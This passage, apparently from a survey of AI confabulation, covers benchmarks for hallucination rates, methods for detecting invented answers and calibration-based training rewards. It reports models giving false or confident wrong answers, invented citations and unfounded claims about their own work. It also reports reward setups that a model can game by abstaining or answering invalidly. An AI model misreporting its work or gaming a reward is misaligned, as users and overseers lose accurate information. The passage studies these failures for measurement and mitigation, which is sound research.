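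Confessions also depend on the model's ability to recognise its mistakes. OpenAI found that nearly all the violations that confessions missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. The method therefore works best on false reports that are closest to lies. A model that has confabulated without any internal sign of doubt may repeat the error in its confession, unless the request makes it reread the log and notice that the test never ran.

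## How confabulation is measured

Nobody knows what share of a model's statements is false in ordinary use, because people check so few of them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The increase may reflect lawyers using models more and courts getting better at spotting invented citations, so it doesn't show that models got worse. To measure the rate of false answers, a tester has to ask questions with known answers and decide how to score "I don't know".

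### Questions with one short answer

The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each question has one short answer that shouldn't change over time, and an AI grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the model has no search tool, the test measures the knowledge stored in its weights.

SimpleQA has become too easy to separate the best models when they can use search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and search. It also cites an estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, so these errors could account for more than half of GPT-5's remaining failures.

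SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions from which Google researchers removed duplicates and wrong reference answers. On this version, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.5% right and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Accuracy alone doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro answered the other 27.9% of questions wrongly or declined to answer them. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini showed how much this can affect the rate of false answers.

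### Counting wrong answers and refusals separately

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, built a benchmark that reports these outcomes separately. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

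Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy. According to the same document, it also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

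Let $C$, $W$, $P$ and $D$ be the numbers of correct, wrong, partial and declined answers, and $T$ their total. The benchmark's three measures, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines them, are then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{T},\qquad \text{net score}=100\,\frac{C-W}{T},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{W+P+D}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. It uses the same rule as the one-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues tested.

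Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Net score | 60 − 30 = 30 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 5/55 = 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 30/90 = 33% | 5/50 = 10% |

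A is more accurate, but B does better on every other measure. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer loses $k$ points, A scores $60-30k$ and B scores $45-5k$, so B is ahead whenever $k$ is above 0.6. Someone who can check each answer in a few seconds might reasonably prefer A.

The hallucination rate measures how often A gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Because the rate leaves out the 60 questions A answered correctly, its value of 75% is higher than the chance that an answer from A is wrong, which is 33%.

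This measure can get worse when a model improves. If A learned the answers to five of the ten questions it had declined, it would have 65 right, 30 wrong and 5 declined. It would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 75% to 86%.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, but people often misread it as a share of all questions. Voss, for example, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Voss also gives the model's accuracy as at least 45%, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of the questions, and the model gave a wrong answer to no more than about 2.3% of them. The article also compares the 4.2% with rates of 3.3% to 7% for three models on a summarising test, but those rates measure mismatches between a summary and the text supplied.

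### The leaderboard in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon the best net score on version 1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it. The next table combines Artificial Analysis' figures for four models, each at a high or maximum reasoning setting. Figures marked "about" come from applying the formulas above to the published ones, and the last column excludes partial answers.

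| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 54 | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 48 | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 46 | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but its net score is 13 points higher. It gives about 21 more right answers and about 7 more wrong ones than Carbon per 100 questions. A user who can't check the answers might still prefer Carbon, or even Argon, whose answers are the least likely to be wrong.

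The two Gemini models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon answered ten more correctly than Argon did, but also two or three more incorrectly. Carbon's hallucination rate is also higher at high reasoning effort (11%) than at medium effort (4%). Longer reasoning may lead the model to find a plausible answer more often and give it instead of declining, but the published scores can't confirm this.

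A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because declining to answer doesn't count as hallucinating. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Its name suggests it has 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store the answers to most specialist questions, so it probably declines most of them.

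Combining the same results differently can change the rankings. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index uses two measures in place of the net score. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and the share of non-correct replies that weren't wrong has a weight of 5%. On these figures, Fable 5.2 and Carbon would each earn about 10 Index points from the two measures, despite the 13-point gap in their net scores. The program that always declines would earn 5.

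Small gaps on the leaderboard mean little, because each model answers each question only once. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points.

Progress over the past year has been much larger than that. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so the real gain is probably at least as large as the rise from about zero to 67.

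### Long answers with citations

People also ask models for explanations, which can contain dozens of claims, and then ask follow-up questions. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, tests this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding.

The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, with 50 more based on past California bar exams. Fan and colleagues based the research questions on papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. The medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and one asks for five Scala libraries that use a particular method to keep the computers in a cluster in sync.

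After the tested model answers, a second model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Except in coding conversations, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

To check the citations, an AI judge works through four steps:

1. It extracts claims that have both a cited source and some content attributed to that source.
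2. It searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, and opens the most promising pages, including PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test in the last step. In one of the researchers' examples, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and is cited correctly, but the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A checker that only looked up the title would have passed the claim.

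Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, the whole citation fails if the year or page number is wrong or the source supports only part of the claim. A true statement with a slightly wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, and the rates overstate how often the models' statements were false. However, the judge doesn't count a claim as hallucinated if a technical error, such as a missing page, prevents it from checking the source. An invented web address also leads to a missing page, so this rule could leave some invented sources uncounted.

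Code rarely cites sources, so a different judge looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that don't exist. For example, `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` calls a real Python function with an invented argument. A response with even one such error counts as hallucinated. So the coding rates are shares of responses, while the other rates are shares of claims, but the benchmark's overall average combines them.

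To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the seed questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims per answer. That gave up to 1,500 claims per domain for each model. In coding they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 responses. These are some of the resulting hallucination rates, averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Research | Medical |
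|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

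Larger models did better within the GPT-5 and Claude families. Most models also made fewer errors in Python than in less common languages. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model invented a package, function or argument in 49% of Python turns and 83% of Elixir turns. Temperature made almost no difference. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1.

All of these models are from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The rates are useful mainly for comparing conditions, such as early and late turns.

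In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates generally rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared in later turns. The count was 34 out of 166 (20%) for GPT-5.2 without thinking and 16 out of 433 (4%) for DeepSeek Reasoner.

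Most of the wrong references never reappeared, so repeating them can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is told to ask a question that is "specific and focused", and specific questions tend to require rarer facts. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

In coding, the confabulation rate fell over the three turns. The conversations began with broad requests to build something and narrowed to tasks such as fixing one function, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

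Reasoning helped some models but not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

The researchers also tested when models decline to answer, using a separate set of 350 short questions. Some asked about obscure but real things, such as the dimensions of "Surface 6", a work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Others asked about invented ones, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by the nonexistent Aisha K. Belmonte. The models declined more often when the artwork or paper was invented, and made up answers more often when it was real but obscure. This fits the finding that familiar names can suppress refusals, since an obscure artist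 may appear in the training data just often enough to be familiar. A test with only invented subjects would therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

### The effect of web search

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It was much better at preventing invented sources than at making claims match their sources. On the research questions, the two kinds of failure changed as follows:

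| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Under the judge's rules, a claim with a bad citation also fails the second test, so the second column includes most or all of the failures in the first. With search, GPT-5.2 cited a real source about 94% of the time, but about half of its claims lacked support. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so a model may have found the right paper, seen only its title and summary, and filled in the details from memory.

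Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopedia-like pages more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. They suggest this is probably why Claude did better. If so, Opus 4.5's advantage came partly from choosing sources that were easier to read, and it might not help a user who needs the original research.

The rate rose in two cases when the models could search, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case, whereas it halved GPT-5.2's rate on coding. Search may help little with coding if the model looks up the general approach and then writes the function calls from memory.

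A model's use of search can improve faster than its memory. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks test the two separately. It found that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search questions and 35% lower on the memory questions. Even so, no model it tested reached 70% accuracy overall.

Products that search can still attach the wrong source to a correct answer. Voss describes an October 2026 comparison of AI platforms by the marketing agency First Page Sage. On the three lowest-ranked platforms, citations were wrong more often than answers. A test that grades only the answer would miss the citation errors.

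A score with search also depends on whether the model uses the search tool. Opus 4.8 almost never searched in the *Seinfeld* tests, so its score with search mostly measured its memory.

### Why the rankings disagree

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. LongFact, an older benchmark, asks for long answers about well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on it without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without thinking or search averaged 71.8%. Part of the gap comes from HalluHard's strict rule on citations and part from its obscure subjects. Neither figure is the rate a typical user would see.

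Benchmark makers tend to remove questions once most models can answer them, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1. A model can therefore score lower on a new version without having become worse, and scores on a regularly updated test can understate progress.

A model's instructions affect how often it declines to answer, as Kalai and colleagues found when they told GPT-5-mini to guess. HalluHard instead pressures models by asking for citations, which a model without search has to produce from memory. Models declined much more often in its short-question test than in its long conversations, where a model seems able to give a general answer even if it can't supply the details.

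A model can also do well on tests for one kind of confabulation and badly on tests for another, so it helps to test each kind separately. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for factual errors, factual errors in other languages, false premises, honesty under pressure and invented inputs, such as the contents of a missing attachment. Mythos 5 later did better than Opus 4.8 on factual questions but worse on missing attachments.

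Automated judges add errors of their own, and these distort low rates the most. Suppose a judge gets a share $e$ of its verdicts wrong, equally for true and false claims. If the true error rate is $r$, the judge will report

$$r(1-e)+(1-r)\,e.$$

When the judge's error rate $e$ is 5%, a true rate of 40% is measured as 41%, but a true rate of 4% is measured as 8.6%. In the second case, more than half of the reported errors are correct answers that the judge mislabeled.

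To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. If the judge were equally likely to misjudge supported and unsupported claims, Opus 4.5's true rates of unsupported research claims would be about 95% without search and 23% with it, compared with the measured 83.9% and 29.5%. Search would then help more than the published figures suggest. The sample was small and covered only one domain, so the corrected rates are very uncertain.

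Grading a short answer against a reference is much easier than reading a paper, so the judge's error rate on AA-Omniscience is presumably lower. The company uses three judges for some of its other tests, to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. It uses only one for AA-Omniscience, which seems reasonable because the judge has a reference answer to compare with.

The reference answer can also be wrong. If an answer key uses an outdated height for Mount Bartle Frere from an old government web page, a model that gives the current height will be marked wrong. SimpleQA avoids this problem by asking only about facts that shouldn't change, so it can't measure stale recall.

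HalluHard also excludes stale recall, treating outdated training data as a separate problem. A claim passes if the cited source supports it, so a model that accurately describes a medical guideline from 2022 can get full marks even if a newer guideline has replaced it. In coding, the judge looks for functions that don't exist, so a deprecated function that still runs should also pass. Only tests that check the date or version, such as the benchmarks for library changes, can catch these errors.

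Published questions can also leak into training data, which would raise a model's score without making it more reliable elsewhere. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the two sets of questions are about equally hard, but it can't rule out later leaks, because models tested at launch had little or no chance to train on the newly published questions.

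## How to detect a confabulated answer

Outside of benchmarks, someone who asks a model a question usually doesn't have an answer key, so a detector has to judge the answer from other evidence. It can use more answers from the same model, the model's hidden states, or outside documents.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

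### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest check is to have the model state its confidence, but early results were poor. The first models tested on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, got fewer than 10% right, and their stated confidence was typically more than 80 percentage points off.

More recent models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Some of the questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. They used the Brier score,

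$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0.24 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

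*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on 41 finance questions, three times each, and supplied the documents they needed. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers and averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was that confident in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence may be smaller than it looks, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million".

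Stated confidence can help rank answers even when the percentages are far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. For the 87 conjectures that the researchers counted, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled nine (10%). It settled four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%), and the AUROC was 0.71. Confidence in a recalled fact may behave differently from these forecasts, though.

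### Asking the same question again

A model's repeated answers to a question should agree if it has stored the fact, and will often differ if it is guessing. The early detector SelfCheckGPT relied on this idea, which *CausalGaze* (2026) summarises. The method needs no database and works on any model's output.

Comparing the wording isn't enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method has three steps:

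1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The measure is semantic entropy,

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x),$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls into group $c$. The researchers estimated it from the model's token probabilities or, where they had none, from the share of answers in each group. Both versions worked about equally well.

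Suppose someone asks for a scientist's year of birth and the ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two. The entropy is then

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. A system can then flag or withhold any answer whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

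Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long out of date. Some errors came from how the method grouped answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

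For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This avoids mistaking a change of topic for a disagreement, but it multiplies the computation required.

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning in 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the method tends to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, since an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little.

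The larger models in that study made fewer errors that varied between samples, but at least as many that stayed consistent. Repeat sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes more generally that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

### Changing the context

A model may repeat an answer only because the prompt is always the same. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* by putting a sentence before the question that is on topic but gives no hint of the answer. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they add that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career.

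They sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, then compare the two sets. The result is the cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

$$\mathrm{C3}=1-D(P_{\text{plain}},P_{\text{changed}}),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers used a standard statistical distance, but a simpler one shows the idea. If all the plain answers are A, and the added sentences turn 30% of them into B, the distributions differ by 0.3 and C3 is 0.7.

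The next table gives average AUROCs for 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other methods are agreement between repeated answers, agreement between answers to reworded questions, and stated confidence.

| Task | C3 | Repeated question | Reworded question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Biographies | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
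| Arithmetic problems | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Writing code | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Statistics questions | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for these models. The gain over plain repetition was real but mostly modest, and plain repetition worked better for Llama 3.1 70B on the statistics questions. Rewording the questions did worse than plain repetition, perhaps because the model that rewords them sometimes changes their meaning.

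The C3 scores were also closer to the true chance that an answer was right. On the short factual questions, they were off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for plain repetition and 78 for stated confidence. Part of that gain may come from C3 giving lower scores, since most answers on this test were wrong.

C3 measures only how much a model's guesses change when sentences are added, so it can give a high score to a wrong answer that the model repeats whatever sentence is added. If the guesses split five, three and two both with and without the added sentences, C3 is also 1, although semantic entropy would flag the answer.

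### Reading the model's hidden states

Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, may pick up signals such as whether a name is familiar to the model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

To get training data, they had open models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. It counted as invented if the search found too little evidence either way. For each token $i$, the probe computes

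$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b),$$

where $h_i$ is the token's hidden state in one of the last layers and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so a linear probe leaves the model itself unchanged.

Often only part of a marked phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". The training loss therefore has two parts:

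$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label $y$, which is 1 for invented material and 0 otherwise. The first part scores every token, and the weight $a_i$ is ten times larger for tokens inside a marked phrase. The second part scores each phrase $s$ by the token that the probe rates most likely to be invented. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the highest-rated token in each phrase.

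On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding a small set of trainable weights inside the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but these weights can change what the model writes. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy scored 0.91.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct details, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If an answer contains 90 correct details and 10 invented ones, the probe will flag about 7 invented details and 9 correct ones.

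The researchers also used probes to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" when any token's score was too high. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping answers this way raised the share of attempted answers that were correct, but cutting false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

More complex probes seem to add little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that most of the signal in three models of about 7 billion parameters lay along a single direction. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 and matched or beat 12 more complex designs. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise found almost no difference between linear probes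 and small neural networks. Both studies report higher scores than Obeso and colleagues did, but they used controlled tests on small models, so their results don't show that probes are that accurate in ordinary use.

Probes detect consistent errors less well than varying ones, but still much better than semantic entropy does. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the probes' AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. On consistent errors from a question set that the probes hadn't been trained on, it fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

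Feeding the answer to a second model and adding a probe on that model's hidden states raised these figures to 0.81–0.93 and 0.79–0.88. Different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases.

Probes for invented names can also miss false links between real ones. When Claude credited Karpathy with someone else's paper, both Karpathy and the paper were real.

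### Checking each claim against a source

A source check compares the answer with outside evidence, whereas the other detectors all look for signs of error in the model. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, which split a text into claims and then look for evidence themselves. HalluHard's judge also splits a text into claims, but it starts from a cited source.

Checking each statement separately matters because true and false statements often appear in the same answer. When Fable 5 was helping Sánchez prepare the finance study, it gave accurate tables of results along with three unfounded statements about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. A single score for the whole answer would have hidden this mix.

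The way a program splits an answer into claims can affect the result. The pipeline in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) splits the answer before it processes the evidence, so that the evidence can't influence the wording of the claims. It keeps negations, quantities and dates, since dropping one can change what a claim means. It then compares each claim with individual passages and then with the full set of documents, because the support may be spread over several passages.

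The judge also needs more than two verdicts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "supported", "irrelevant", "unverifiable" and "non-factual". An unverifiable claim may be true, so a tool that labels it false would mislead the reader.

Source checks also make mistakes. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, which is a source check, on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors. It caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. If these false alarms were independent, an answer with 20 correct details would have about a 97% chance of being flagged at least once. This is a serious problem for systems that reject a whole answer over one bad claim, as the Retromorphic pipeline does.

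The cost is also high. One sentence can contain dozens of claims, each of which may need several searches and model calls.

### Testing an outdated function call

Suppose a user asks how to solve a least-squares problem in the current version of PyTorch, and the model answers with the old call, `torch.lstsq(b, A)`. The user asks ten times and gets the same answer each time, as often happens when old examples dominate the training text.

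| Detector | Extra work | Earliest it can run | Result for the old call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One short reply | After the answer | Probably passes it |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus grouping | After several full answers | Entropy of 0, so passes it |
| C3 | About 60 answers, plus comparisons | After both sets of answers | Passes it unless the added sentences change the call |
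| Probe | Almost none once trained | Before or during the answer | Uncertain |
| Source check | Searches and model calls for each claim | After each complete claim | Catches it, given current documentation |

None of these studies tested detectors on outdated calls, so the entries for stated confidence and the probe are guesses. But no improvement to the first four methods would let them detect a change made after the model was trained. A model trained before PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.lstsq` would give the same answers, with the same hidden states and stated confidence, the day before the change and the day after, so a detector needs information from outside the model.

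If the training text included the change, a probe or an added sentence might reveal some trace of the new call. But even if one of the ten answers used the new call, the entropy would be only 0.33, which might well fall below a typical threshold.

The source check works only if the source covers the current version, since a tutorial from 2020 would support the old call. The claim also has to keep the words "in the current version", because the old call was once correct. The judge may have seen the old call in training, so it should rely only on the supplied text. The prompt in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the judge to do this and to reject any claim the text doesn't support, even if the claim might be true.

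Only probes need access to a model's weights, because they read hidden states. They can flag a word as the model writes it, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also covers probes that read the hidden states before the answer begins. Someone using a commercial model can't read its hidden states, but can run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. In tests among five open models, Obeso and colleagues found that checking one model's text with another model's probe usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. The other methods need only the model's output, as long as semantic entropy is calculated by counting answers.

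To save money, a system could look up only the claims that a cheaper detector flags. FaStFact does something similar, using a confidence check to avoid unnecessary searches. But if the model gives an outdated call confidently every time, the system might never check it against the documentation.

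## Training models to admit what they do not know

A detector does not make the model any less likely to guess. Developers can do that by changing the training reward so that a model scores best when it admits doubt. In experiments, this has sharply reduced confident errors, though the models often gave fewer correct answers too. It works less well on subjects outside the training data.

### Rewarding honest confidence

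In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, and changed the reward to

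$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The second term is the penalty behind the Brier score. A wrong answer costs a full point at 100% confidence but only 0.04 points at 20%.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

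The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. A model that states the true probability earns $p^2$ on average, so the reward also favours giving the answer most likely to be right.

Other rewards for calibration can discourage a model from trying to answer correctly. If the reward leaves out the first $c$ and keeps only the penalty, a model can get a perfect score by writing nothing and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic penalty, also standard in forecasting, gives a model its best expected score when it states its true confidence. But the penalty has no upper limit, so an answer the model doubts can earn less than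 a deliberately wrong one at 0% confidence. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with RLCR guessed right 34% of the time. On real questions the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than RLCR, so the danger depends on the task.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had too little evidence. After each answer, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence.

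The next table compares RLCR with the usual reward. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The six other tests cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

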